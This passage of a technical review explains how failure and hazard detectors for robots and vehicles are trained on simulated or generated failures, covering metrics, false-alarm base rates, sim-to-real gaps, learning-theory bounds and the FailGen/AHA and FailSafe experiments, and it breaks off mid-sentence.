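# Anomaly and hazard detectors for robots and vehicles trained on synthetic failures

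## What hazard detectors do and why their training failures are manufactured

Hazard and anomaly detectors are models that monitor machines such as robot arms, humanoids, drones and automated vehicles, and raise an alarm when something has gone wrong or is about to. A timely alarm lets the machine stop, try again or call for a person. Real failures are rare, and collecting them is costly and sometimes dangerous, so engineers train many of these detectors on failures they manufacture in simulators, by editing recordings, or with image and video generators. A detector that recognises manufactured failures may still miss those that arise in use, so the method's value depends on how often it catches them.

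*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) recorded a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic components with one arm, passes it to the other and sets it on a stack. In some recordings, the reel falls during the handover. The fall is easy to see on camera, but an alarm at that point is too late to save the reel. The cause can occur a moment earlier, when the giving hand opens before the receiving hand carries enough of the weight. *SynManDex* (2026), a study of dexterous grasping, lists this error as "release slip".

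That earlier moment is hard to make out in images. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), which put OpenAI's model in control of robots, closed fingers or a tilted carton could look like a secure grasp while the table or the other hand still bore the load. Force readings help, but simple rules for using them can fail. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), a robot that let go almost at first contact often dropped the object before the person had hold of it. When the robot used a rule based on the object's weight, it released light objects too early and kept hold of heavy ones.

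The monitor that Santhosh and colleagues trained for the reel task receives three camera views, with seven frames spread over 1.2 seconds, and no force or joint readings. It reports whether a failure is under way at the last frame. The labels separate the failure from its visible aftermath. Otherwise, a model could learn to recognise a reel lying on the table and raise its alarm after the event.

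### Failure, hazard and anomaly

A failure is an attempt that does not produce the intended outcome, like the dropped reel. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a kindergarten robot that puts a can down two centimetres from the edge of a table. The robot has done its task, but a child who runs past and bumps the table can knock the can off. An anomaly is an observation that departs from normal operation, dangerous or not. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a robot was given a green towel to clean up a spill when its training data contained only white and grey ones. The green towel was an anomaly, but the robot could still finish the job.

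Anomalies can also occur without failures in ordinary operation. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) counted 7 failures in 85 robot-to-person handovers. It also counted 18 errors in motion planning, alignment and hand tracking that led only to adjustments afterwards. A detector would have been correct to flag all 18 as anomalies, but not as failures.

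*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of recorded robot attempts, distinguishes execution failures, in which a sensible action does not succeed, from planning failures, in which the intended action was wrong before the robot moved.

Detection means reporting that a failure or hazard is present. Anticipation means warning that one is coming, and how early the warning comes matters as well as whether it is correct. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) has a part for each. One part scores the current camera image for risk. The other predicts what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after the robot's next movement, and scores that prediction for risk. It takes the movement into account because the same scene can lead to recovery or failure depending on what the robot does next. In the reel task, detection would flag a slipping reel,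 and anticipation would flag a command to open the hand passing the reel before the other hand has gripped it.

### Four designs

A policy is the model that chooses a robot's actions, and a rollout is one recorded attempt by that policy. Most detectors follow one of four designs, which differ mainly in the data they need.

A classifier trained on synthetic failures learns from labelled examples of success and failure. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created *Guardian*, a purpose-built detector, by fine-tuning a base model on about 36,000 examples, with failures constructed from successful runs. The base model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text. To check the execution of a step, *Guardian* takes a description of the step and images from before and after it, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Because it needs the "after"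 image, this check cannot catch a reel while it is falling.

A normal-only detector needs no examples of failure. Xu and colleagues fitted a score to successful demonstrations. The score rises when the robot's observations stop resembling those demonstrations, and it triggers an alarm when it passes a limit set on further successful runs. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a humanoid, reading its body sensors 50 times a second. The model learned normal motion in simulation, and three one-minute runs of the real robot working properly were enough to set its limits. These detectors can mistake anything new, such as a green towel, for a fault. *SAFE* (2025) argues that this approach is too strict for general-purpose policies, which often meet tasks they have not seen before.

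A general-purpose VLM with no robot training can also be given the instruction and the recording and asked whether the attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues note that developers already use such verdicts as training rewards, data filters and triggers for a retry, typically as if they were ground truth. Pacaud and colleagues doubt that general visual knowledge carries over easily, because robot footage differs a good deal from the web images these models were trained on. Large VLMs are also slow to query while a robot is moving.

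The remaining design reads the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* attaches a network of one or two layers to the last hidden layer of a vision-language-action model, a VLM-based policy that outputs robot movements. It needs successful and failed rollouts of that policy, with one label per rollout. In one of its examples, the internal features stay in a normal range until the robot drops a pot, then move into a region shared with failed runs of other tasks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) first splits the activations into separate features, so that an alarm comes with some explanation of what changed inside the policy. Detectors of this design depend on one policy. *RAFAIL* (2026) points out that such features may not be easy to obtain across architectures, and instead uses successful demonstrations to learn which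 relations between objects matter to the task.

### Why real failures are scarce

Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because people record demonstrations for robots to imitate. To collect failures, someone has to run a policy until it goes wrong and then label the result, which Pacaud and colleagues describe as slow and unsafe. The 80 source recordings for the reel task included 35 failures and only 10 handover drops, so Santhosh and colleagues added generated video. Failures also become rarer as policies improve. At one failure per 1,000 runs, collecting a hundred examples takes about 100,000 runs.

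A large operator can gather more failures. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drew on over 235,000 robot picks in an Amazon warehouse and published more than 19,000 images and 4,000 videos of defects, but these covered only two broad kinds, picking several objects at once and damaging the packaging. Robots that reset themselves can also gather data quickly. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that collected roughly 2,000 trajectories in about two hours. However, this approach only suits failures that cause no damage or injury.

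Variety is a separate problem from quantity. In the simple task of putting a square on a peg, Xu and colleagues saw a single policy fail to pick up the square, lose it early or late, and place it at several different tilts. They conclude that failures may be too diverse to enumerate. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of them at Amazon Robotics, say much the same of real failures in general.

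Synthetic hazard data consists of training examples of failures or hazards that someone simulated, edited or generated. Natural failures, by contrast, happen on their own during an attempt at a task. A mistake that a person stages on a real robot is therefore not natural, even though the footage is real.

### From a list of failures to a monitor in use

The work usually begins with choosing failure types. Odinokov and Yavorskiy derive them from safety engineering. They list everything worth protecting, the ways each thing could be harmed, and a concrete chain of events leading to each harm. For example, stored goods could be dropped because a gripper's torque is badly calibrated. Pacaud and colleagues drew on existing catalogues of robot errors to choose four execution failures for their simulator: the gripper does not close, it misses the object, it handles the wrong object, or it leaves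 the object in the wrong place or state. This list omits, for example, a hand that opens too early during a handover. A classifier may still generalise to failures missing from its list, but its training does not guarantee this.

To create failures in a simulator, engineers can disturb a successful run directly. With real recordings, Pacaud and colleagues either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the footage, or replaced the final image with the first one to suggest that nothing had happened. Engineers can also use a world model, a generative model that predicts what a scene will look like after given actions.

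Labels for manufactured failures need checking even though the maker knows what was broken, because a disturbed run can still succeed. For real runs, Qi and colleagues observe that success-or-failure labels often come automatically from system logs, while explanations of what went wrong need expensive expert time. Labelling when a failure began also takes extra work. Mitash and colleagues had annotators mark the first frame in which a defect becomes visible. Liu and colleagues avoided that labour by giving every failed run a risk target that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, regardless of when the trouble began.

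A trained detector outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Santhosh and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed failures against false alarms on real validation recordings. Other methods set it from successful runs, with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. Developers then test the detector in simulation, then on real data, and finally monitor it in use. They can use the failures it misses and its false alarms in the next round of training.

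Each test supports claims only about the failures it contains. Pacaud and colleagues compared their synthetic failures with ones that a policy had produced by itself, three for each of 92 tasks, and found a similar mix of types. This check is useful and too rare, but the 92 tasks also ran in a simulator. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a manufactured failure can carry a visible trace of how it was made, and that a detector can score well by recognising the trace.

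### How to read the scores

A detector's recall is the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal cases it flags. According to Mitash and colleagues, warehouse operations typically need recall above 0.95 with a false alarm rate below 0.01. Their video baseline had a recall of 0.73 and a false alarm rate of 0.13.

Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. With one failure per 1,000 runs, a model that always predicts success is 99.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures and the share of successes that the model classifies correctly, so the same model scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

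Unlike both of these measures, average precision does not depend on a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. To get the average, all cases are ranked from most to least suspicious, and the precision is calculated at each real failure in the list and then averaged. If there are two failures, ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of failures in the data, so an average precision of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the cases are failures, but far better than chance when one in a hundred is.

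For warning time, Liu and colleagues divide the moment of the first alarm by the length of the run and average over the failed runs, counting a miss as 1. Lower is better, but the number means nothing alone, since a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run does splendidly on it. In their tests on one policy, an older method called Diff-DAgger gave the earliest alarms, on average 16% of the way through, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Their main score therefore combines the two concerns:

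½ × (average of 1 − t/T over failed runs, with 0 for a miss + share of successful runs without an alarm)

Here t is the time of the first alarm and T is the length of the run. A failure detected 60% of the way through the run scores 0.4. The formula doesn't include when the failure began, so that alarm could come before the reel slips or after it has landed. To show that a detector anticipated a failure, a test must also record when the failure happened.

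### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one run in 1,000 fails, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Its balanced accuracy of 0.925 looks excellent, but over 1,000 runs it raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (999 × 0.05), so about 50 of every 51 alarms are false.

With a failure rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, the precision is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is small, precision depends far more on f than on r. Perfect recall would barely change the result above, but a false alarm rate of about 0.09% would make half the alarms true. At this failure rate, even a detector that just met the warehouse limits, with a recall of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, would raise about ten false alarms for each true one. The problem tends not to show up in test sets because they contain similar numbers of successes and failures; 54% of the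 attempts in *FailBench* are failures.

The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Many false alarms are acceptable if each one makes a robot arm pause for a second, but very few are acceptable if each one makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per decision or per run. A monitor that decides five times a second makes 150 decisions in a 30-second run. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 78% of normal runs would contain at least one. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors therefore cluster. Munn and colleagues avoid this problem by counting whole episodes, and in simulation they compare detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.5% of episodes.

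### What differs between simulation and reality

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on simulated data is applied to real data. Its most familiar source is appearance. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists differences in texture, lighting, materials and depth-camera noise, among others.

Contact physics is harder to correct. Most simulators treat objects mainly as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains that they leave out soft deformation, varying friction and stiffness to limit computation. The resulting motion can look plausible but be physically wrong. Such errors matter in a handover because friction and grip determine whether the reel stays in the receiving hand.

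Sensors and motors also behave differently in simulation than in reality. Simulated noise is often simple and random, whereas real noise depends on what the robot is doing and persists from one moment to the next. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), policies trained with simple noise may fail under real noise, and real motors lag behind their commands. These differences directly cause false alarms in a normal-only detector, because even a healthy real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. Munn and colleagues set their limits using short real runs to allow for these differences.

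Better graphics and physics would not remove two other differences between simulation and reality. One is what counts as success. The GPT-6 Astra handover test, for example, could record a success without requiring the carton to stay stable after complete release, so a detector trained on those outcomes would learn to treat some unstable handovers as normal. The other is which situations occur, including hazards, and how often. In a simulated kindergarten, a child bumps the table only if the designer included that event, and the designer also chooses how often it happens.

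## Theory: what a detector can learn from invented anomalies

A detector trained in a simulator learns to separate normal operation from the hazards the designer included. Whether it also recognises a failure nobody simulated depends on where that failure falls relative to the training data. Learning theory makes this dependence precise.

### Classification against a reference distribution

One common definition of an anomaly is an observation in a region where normal data are sparse. Sparsity has to be measured relative to something, and *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) uses a second distribution, the reference, from which an engineer can draw artificial anomalies.

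Let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to the reference. If h(x) = 5, the observation x is five times as common in normal operation as among the artificial anomalies. Now build a training set in which a share s of the examples is normal and the rest, 1 − s, is artificial. By Bayes' rule,

P(normal | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

The classifier that makes the fewest errors calls x normal when this probability exceeds ½. That happens when s·h(x) > 1 − s, or in other words when

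h(x) > ρ, where ρ = (1 − s)/s

With equal numbers of normal and artificial examples, ρ is 1, and the classifier assigns each observation to the group that produces it more often. With nine normal examples for every artificial one, ρ is 1/9, and the classifier accepts as normal some observations that are several times more common among the anomalies.

Steinwart and colleagues also proved that as a classifier's error approaches the minimum, the region it accepts as normal approaches the region where h exceeds ρ. Engineers were already training on artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb, and this result justified the practice. However, it also makes the choice of artificial anomalies part of the definition of an anomaly. If an engineer changes the simulator's list of failures, h changes, even though the robot's normal behaviour does not. Steinwart and colleagues warned that a poor sampling plan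 can lead to poor learning, and that a detector can be almost optimal against its reference and still do badly on real anomalies that differ from it.

The formula is undefined where neither group has any mass, because h is 0/0 there. No example from either group lands in such a region, so two classifiers that disagree only there get identical scores in training and in any test drawn from the same two groups. How each one classifies points there depends on how its boundary happens to extend beyond the data. Where normal observations are rare but artificial anomalies are rarer still, the formula is defined and gives the label "normal".

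*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for synthetic data in general. If the synthetic data cover everything that occurs in reality, and none of it too thinly, the usual guarantees of learning theory still hold. If they cover only part of it, a rule designed to fail on the rest can have the same error on synthetic data as the best possible rule. The damage is limited if both the model's output and the true answer change only gradually as the input changes. The extra error is then at most the probability that a real case is too far from any synthetic one. A simulated drop can therefore cover slightly different drops, but not a reel that snags on a cable.

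### An example with one sensor reading

Suppose a monitor for the reel handover receives a single number, the grip force of the giving hand compared with what is usual at that moment. Normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The engineers simulated one failure, a hand that holds on too hard, and its readings follow N(4,1). The training set contains equal numbers of normal and failure readings.

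The log-odds of failure are the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

They are zero at x = 2, so the best classifier raises an alarm above 2. It catches 97.7% of the simulated failures, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. It looks excellent on any test set from the same simulator.

Then a real hand lets go too early, and the reading is −4. The log-odds are 4 × (−4) − 8 = −24, so the classifier puts the odds at about 26 billion to one that the operation is normal. Only about one normal reading in 32,000 is as low as −4, but such a reading is even rarer for a hand that holds on too hard, and the classifier only compares these two likelihoods. A million more simulated failures of the same kind would not change the result.

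A normal-only rule that flags any reading beyond 3 in either direction catches this failure. It does less well on the failure that the engineers did foresee, catching 84% of cases, while a classifier adjusted to the same false alarm rate, 0.27%, catches 89%. In this example, knowing about a failure type modestly improves detection of that type, but the classifier misses all failures on the other side.

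Both methods miss a hand that grips only slightly too hard and gives a reading of 1.5. The classifier assigns that reading a 12% probability of failure. Lowering the classifier's limit to 1.5 would flag 6.7% of normal readings, and the two-sided rule would have to flag 13.4% to catch the same failure. Better training data cannot help, because normal operation often produces the same reading. Telling the two apart would require another measurement that differs between this failure and normal operation.

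### Adding anomalies with no particular cause

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the error at −4 with a medical example. A classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure labels a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy. The paper proposes adding artificial anomalies drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. The anomaly class then has some density everywhere, so h can no longer grow without limit where normal data are sparse.

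In the grip example, suppose readings spread evenly between −10 and 10 replace a tenth of the simulated failures. The upper boundary stays at 2.00, and a lower one appears at −2.96. The detector now assigns the reading of −4 a 97% probability of being a failure, while the false alarm rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

Lau and colleagues tested the idea on several datasets, including records of network traffic. They trained on normal traffic and one type of attack, then tested on types absent from training. On denial-of-service attacks, a plain classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.345, worse than the 0.431 of a random ranking. It had learned to rank these attacks as more normal than normal traffic, which is the error at −4 in real data. Adding the evenly spread anomalies to the training data raised its score to 0.793. Across all the datasets, this addition improved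 results on 19 of 24 unseen anomaly categories. The gains were less consistent for detectors built on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input.

Evenly spread synthetic anomalies can easily cover the range of one sensor reading, but not the space of possible camera images. Under moderate smoothness assumptions (both of the theorem's smoothness constants set to 1, and a logarithmic factor ignored), the guarantee is that excess error falls as n^(−2/(d+3)). Here d is the number of inputs, and n is the size of the smallest of the three groups of training data: normal data, known anomalies and evenly spread synthetic anomalies. At that rate, halving the excess error takes 4 times as much data with one input, about 180 times as much with twelve, and more than 10^150 times as much with 1,024. The paper's image tests used 1,024 numbers per image and still produced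 good detectors, so this rate describes the worst case, not the usual one. Still, random points in such a space rarely look like anything a robot could encounter.

Engineers can also aim for breadth by combining several methods of generating anomalies. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) does this, generating some points far from all normal data and others just outside its edge, because any single method covers little and can bias the boundary between normal and anomalous data. A simulator that disturbs only the gripper is a single method in this sense.

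### From simulated error to real error

So far the normal data came from the real machine. When they come from a simulator too, both classes can differ from reality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error that results. For any detector in a given class, such as all networks of one architecture,

real error ≤ simulated error + ½·D + λ

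The simulated error is the only term that developers routinely measure. D is the divergence between simulated and real inputs. ½·D is the largest gap, across all pairs of detectors in the class, between how often the two detectors disagree on simulated data and how often they disagree on real data. λ is the lowest sum of simulated and real error that any single detector in the class can achieve. It is large when no detector in the class can be accurate on both simulated and real data, for example because the simulator labels an unstable grasp as a success.

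The grip example shows that a richer class of detectors can lower λ and still leave ½·D large. Suppose the real failures follow N(−4,1), again with equal numbers of normal readings and failures. The classifier with its limit at 2 has a simulated error of 0.02 and a real error of 0.51. If the class contains only detectors with a single limit, λ is 0.53, since none of them can catch failures on both sides. If the class also contains two-sided rules, λ drops to 0.06. But "above 2" and "beyond 2 in either direction" disagree on 1% of the simulated readings and 50% of the real ones, so ½·D is at least 0.49. The two-sided rule works well on the real failures, but nothing in the simulated data favours it over the one-sided rule.

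In practice the bound is almost always too loose to certify a detector. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. If the classifier is wrong on only 5% of each, D is at least 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8, and the bound on the real error is at least 0.9. Networks can often distinguish rendered images from real ones more reliably than that, which raises this minimum towards 1, the highest possible error rate.

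Estimating D from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with product reviews, using a simple linear model with 1,600 inputs and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type. With those numbers, the extra term alone is about 9.7 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 would take around 100 million reviews of each type. They state that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated a range of later bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the sample-size terms.

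Two further obstacles would remain even with unlimited unlabelled data. Estimating λ requires labelled real failures, and simulators are used because these are scarce. The bound also covers only overall error, which, like accuracy, is misleading when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a detector could miss every failure and still meet a proven error limit of 0.01.

The bound is more useful as a guide to which factors matter. In the review experiments, models trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of real data and data from elsewhere, each with its own weight. The more the two differ, the more weight the real examples should get. With roughly the values from their experiments, once there are 3,130 labelled examples from the target domain, the other data no longer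 helps, even in infinite supply. Halving the distance between the domains would raise that number to about 12,500. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) likewise predicts that test error falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows, and that the best share depends on the distance between the two distributions.

### When unseen failures are learnable

A detector trained only on normal data avoids the bias of a failure list, but it has other limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when such a detector can learn to recognise classes it has never seen. They call the task learnable if, for every unseen distribution in a given collection, the detector's error approaches the lowest achievable as the amount of normal data grows.

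If the collection includes every possible distribution, the task is not learnable. For common kinds of neural network with a single normal class, it is also not learnable if the collection includes even one case in which normal and unseen data overlap, such as the grip reading of 1.5. Even when there is no overlap, the task is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of this work, proves similar impossibility results for a measure that depends only on how a detector ranks cases, so choosing a better threshold does not avoid the problem.

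The positive results need stronger conditions. When developers work with a finite number of normal datasets, the task is learnable if and only if a single detector can be nearly the best both at accepting normal data and at rejecting every unseen distribution that might accompany it. A simpler sufficient condition is that every unseen observation lies at least a fixed distance from every normal one. If the range of inputs is also bounded, a detector that flags whatever is far from its nearest normal example will succeed with enough data.

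Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that separation without a gap can fail because any finite sample of normal data is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing normal from abnormal. They found that a smooth distribution, either normal or abnormal, can replace the gap. Whether they assume a gap or smoothness, they can say in advance how many samples are enough only if the normal data stay within a known range. Otherwise a detector eventually learns the task, but nobody can say beforehand how many normal runs it will need.

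For a robot, both the failure and the sensors determine whether there is a gap between normal and anomalous data. Releasing an object slightly too early may overlap with normal releases in camera images but be clearly separate from them in force readings.

### Why varied outliers can help anyway

These impossibility results concern the worst case in a collection, and real failures may be easier to detect. The best-known evidence for this is *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains a model on its original task with normal data and adds a penalty that depends on how the model responds to a large set of outliers. In image classification, the penalty typically pushes the model towards equal confidence in every class when the input is an outlier. The model also became better at detecting test outliers from different datasets, so it had learned cues that were not specific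 to its training outliers.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) explains theoretically when training on invented anomalies works. Its bound on a detector's error includes a term for the difference between training outliers and real ones. More varied outliers reduce this term, but simply adding more examples does not. The proof assumes that the training outliers are a subset of those that occur in reality, which is generous for simulated failures, since a rendered image of a dropped reel is not a real camera image of one.

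Later tests found limits to outlier exposure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two image classifiers that were identical except that one was trained with it. The exposed classifier was better at detecting most sets of unfamiliar objects, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It was also over 10% less accurate on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. This is worrying for robots, because objects look different when a detector moves from a simulator to a real camera. For road scenes, engineers paste unrelated objects into street images. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns of overfitting to the pasted examples and notes that few researchers have studied how the choice of objects affects the result.

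### What randomising the simulator adds

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the simulator. Engineers vary textures, lighting, friction and other settings at random, rather than trying to match reality exactly, so that reality may resemble one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2017 experiment in which a vision model trained only on randomised synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. It also describes a 2018 study of four-legged robots in which randomising the dynamics was not enough, and the robots walked only after the engineers improved the simulator's model of the motors.

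Most of the theory here is about controllers, not detectors. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), earlier work bounded the loss from simulator to reality, but the bound grows with the number N of candidate simulators as N³ log N, so going from 10 candidates to 100 makes it 2,000 times looser. The paper instead analyses fitting the range of variation to recordings from the real machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) adds that the known bounds assume a finite set of possible actions, whereas most robots move continuously. More importantly for safety, *SPiDR* (2025) shows that a controller can keep within a safety limit on average across randomised simulators and still break it on the real machine.

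Randomisation mainly widens the range of readings that a detector treats as normal. This should reduce false alarms when the real robot behaves a little differently from the simulated one. It does not add failure types that the designer left out, and it can hide failures that the detector would otherwise have caught. If randomisation doubles the standard deviation of normal grip readings to 2, the limits of a three-standard-deviation rule move from 3 to 6, and its recall on the failures around 4 falls from 84% to 2%.

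### Two predictions

If this account is right, the range of failure types in the training data should matter more than the number of examples of each. A detector should do well on the types it was trained on and similar ones, but it may do worse than chance on failures that depart from normal operation in some other direction. Testing for this weakness requires withholding whole failure types from training, not just some examples of each.

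The other prediction is that adding real failures to the training data should help a great deal when simulated and real failures are very different, and very little when they are similar. Experiments that mix simulated and real robot recordings can test this directly.

An early test of both comes from factory inspection. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) trained classifiers to find damage on the standard crates that factories use to move parts. It measured the probability that a defective crate gets a higher anomaly score than an intact one, which is 0.50 by chance. This probability was 0.70 with synthetic defects only, 0.81 with 5% of the real defects added, and 0.88 with 10%. The study also measured the angle between the directions in which synthetic and real defects depart from normal images. In the grip example, a real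 failure at −4 would be at 180 degrees to the simulated ones.

| Images | Angle between synthetic and real defects | Score, synthetic defects only | Score, 10% of real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures from a public benchmark | 42° | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Objects from the same benchmark | 65° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Factory crates | 73° | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The pattern fits the second prediction, although there are only three groups of images and the crates may also be harder for other reasons. A different comparison on the crates gives some support to the prediction about coverage. Detectors trained on intact crates and smooth random noise, which was not meant to imitate real damage, scored between 0.87 and 0.90. They matched the classifier trained on a tenth of the real defects and clearly beat the one trained only on purpose-made synthetic damage.

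## Experiments inside the simulator: failures made by disturbing successful runs

The easiest way to make a failure in a simulator is to spoil a run that works. A script already moves the robot arm through the task, so an engineer can change one movement, run the script again and know what went wrong. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025) automated this in *AHA* with a program called FailGen (unrelated to *FailureGen*, the study of the reel handover). They used its output to train a VLM, also called AHA, that judges whether a robot has completed a step and, if not, explains why.

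### How FailGen spoils a run

FailGen runs on RLBench, a simulator with scripted solutions to many manipulation tasks. Pacaud and colleagues used the same simulator for part of *Guardian*'s training data. Each script is a series of keyframes, the poses the gripper must reach in order. Two consecutive keyframes form one step, such as grasping a cube.

Duan and colleagues decided what to disturb by reviewing two large collections of robot recordings and watching policies trained by imitation, from which they identified seven failure types. The last column below gives an example of each type for the task of putting a cube in a drawer.

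| Failure type | What FailGen changes | Possible effect in the drawer task |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the gripper command | The arm travels to the drawer without the cube |
| Slip | Opens the gripper five time steps into the grip | The cube falls on the way |
| Misplaced keyframe | Shifts a position by up to half a metre | The gripper closes beside the cube |
| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper by up to 180 degrees | The fingers meet the drawer handle at a bad angle |
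| Missing rotation | Blocks a turn that the task needs | The gripper reaches the handle but cannot hold it |
| Wrong order | Rearranges the keyframes | The cube arrives while the drawer is still closed |
| Wrong object | Applies the movements meant for one object to another | Something else ends up in the drawer |

Some changes do not make the run fail. For example, blocking a rotation has no effect at a keyframe where the gripper did not need to turn. FailGen therefore tries each failure type at each keyframe and keeps the combinations that fail RLBench's built-in success check.

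In the drawer task, for example, FailGen moves the keyframes that carry the cube ahead of those that open the drawer. When it runs the altered script, the arm brings the cube to a closed drawer, and the run fails the check for task completion. FailGen stores the failure type, keyframes and settings in a configuration file and uses it to generate training examples in bulk.

Each example consists of an image, a question and an answer. The image is a grid of frames, with one row per camera and one column per keyframe. Columns for keyframes the robot has not reached yet are white. The question describes the current step and asks whether it succeeded. The answer gives a verdict and an explanation tied to the failure type, such as "No, the robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle".

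### AHA's training and scores

Duan and colleagues generated about 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. They mixed these with 665,000 general questions about images and 100,000 exercises in locating objects, so robot failures made up only 6% of the training data. The general material helped preserve the knowledge already in the base model, LLaVA-v1.5. They trained the language model and the layers connecting it to the image encoder, which they left unchanged.

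AHA was tested on ten RLBench tasks absent from training, on four tasks in another simulator (ManiSkill), and on RoboFail, a set of recordings of a real robot arm. People staged the failures in RoboFail. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no verdicts for AHA and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Test set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o shown five examples | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
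| New RLBench tasks, about 11,000 questions | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| ManiSkill, 130 questions | 0.688 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| RoboFail, real recordings | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.643 |

AHA's perfect score on ManiSkill is less impressive than it looks, because FailGen made those failures too and GPT-4o came close after seeing five examples. On the real recordings, AHA's lead is small. If that test had 56 questions, which would fit all the scores in the table, AHA answered four more correctly than GPT-4o with examples.

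There is also no false alarm rate. Duan and colleagues describe all three test sets as failure datasets, and the RoboFail sample that Navasardyan and colleagues later included in *FailBench* contains only failures. A model that always answers "no" gets a perfect score on such a set. GPT-4o may have learned from the five examples what these failures look like, or only that the answer is usually "no".

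The comparison with the base model is also hard to interpret. LLaVA-v1.5 scored between 0 and 0.08, but in two of the three sample answers that Duan and colleagues print, it describes the picture without giving a verdict. Part of AHA's improvement therefore came from learning to answer the question.

Pacaud and colleagues later measured GPT-4o at 0.80 on RoboFail and quoted AHA's 0.64 from the original paper. They noted that AHA's dataset was not available outside the project. The two studies used different prompts and image formats, so their scores can't be used to rank the models. But their GPT-4o scores differ by 25 points, much more than AHA's lead over GPT-4o in the original paper.

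AHA's feedback helped other robot software in simulation. Duan and colleagues used it to revise the rewards for training policies, to correct task plans and to check completed steps. Success rates were on average 21.4 percentage points higher than with GPT-4 models. The gain ranged from 5 points for checking steps to 37 for correcting plans.

Duan and colleagues also trained versions of AHA on between 3,000 and 60,000 failure examples and found that scores on the ManiSkill set rose with the number of examples. They did not vary the number of failure types, so the experiment does not test the theoretical prediction that variety matters more than quantity. They acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data, and suggest letting trained policies fail by themselves in simulation to collect a wider range.

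### Pairing each failure with a recovery

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each simulated failure with a movement the robot can execute, because an explanation such as "the gripper should move left" does not specify how far to move.

Their program works in ManiSkill, where a motion planner takes the arm through a series of poses, A, B, C and D. It shifts or rotates one of them, say B, or makes the arm freeze for a while. If the task then fails, the program keeps the run and looks for a recovery:

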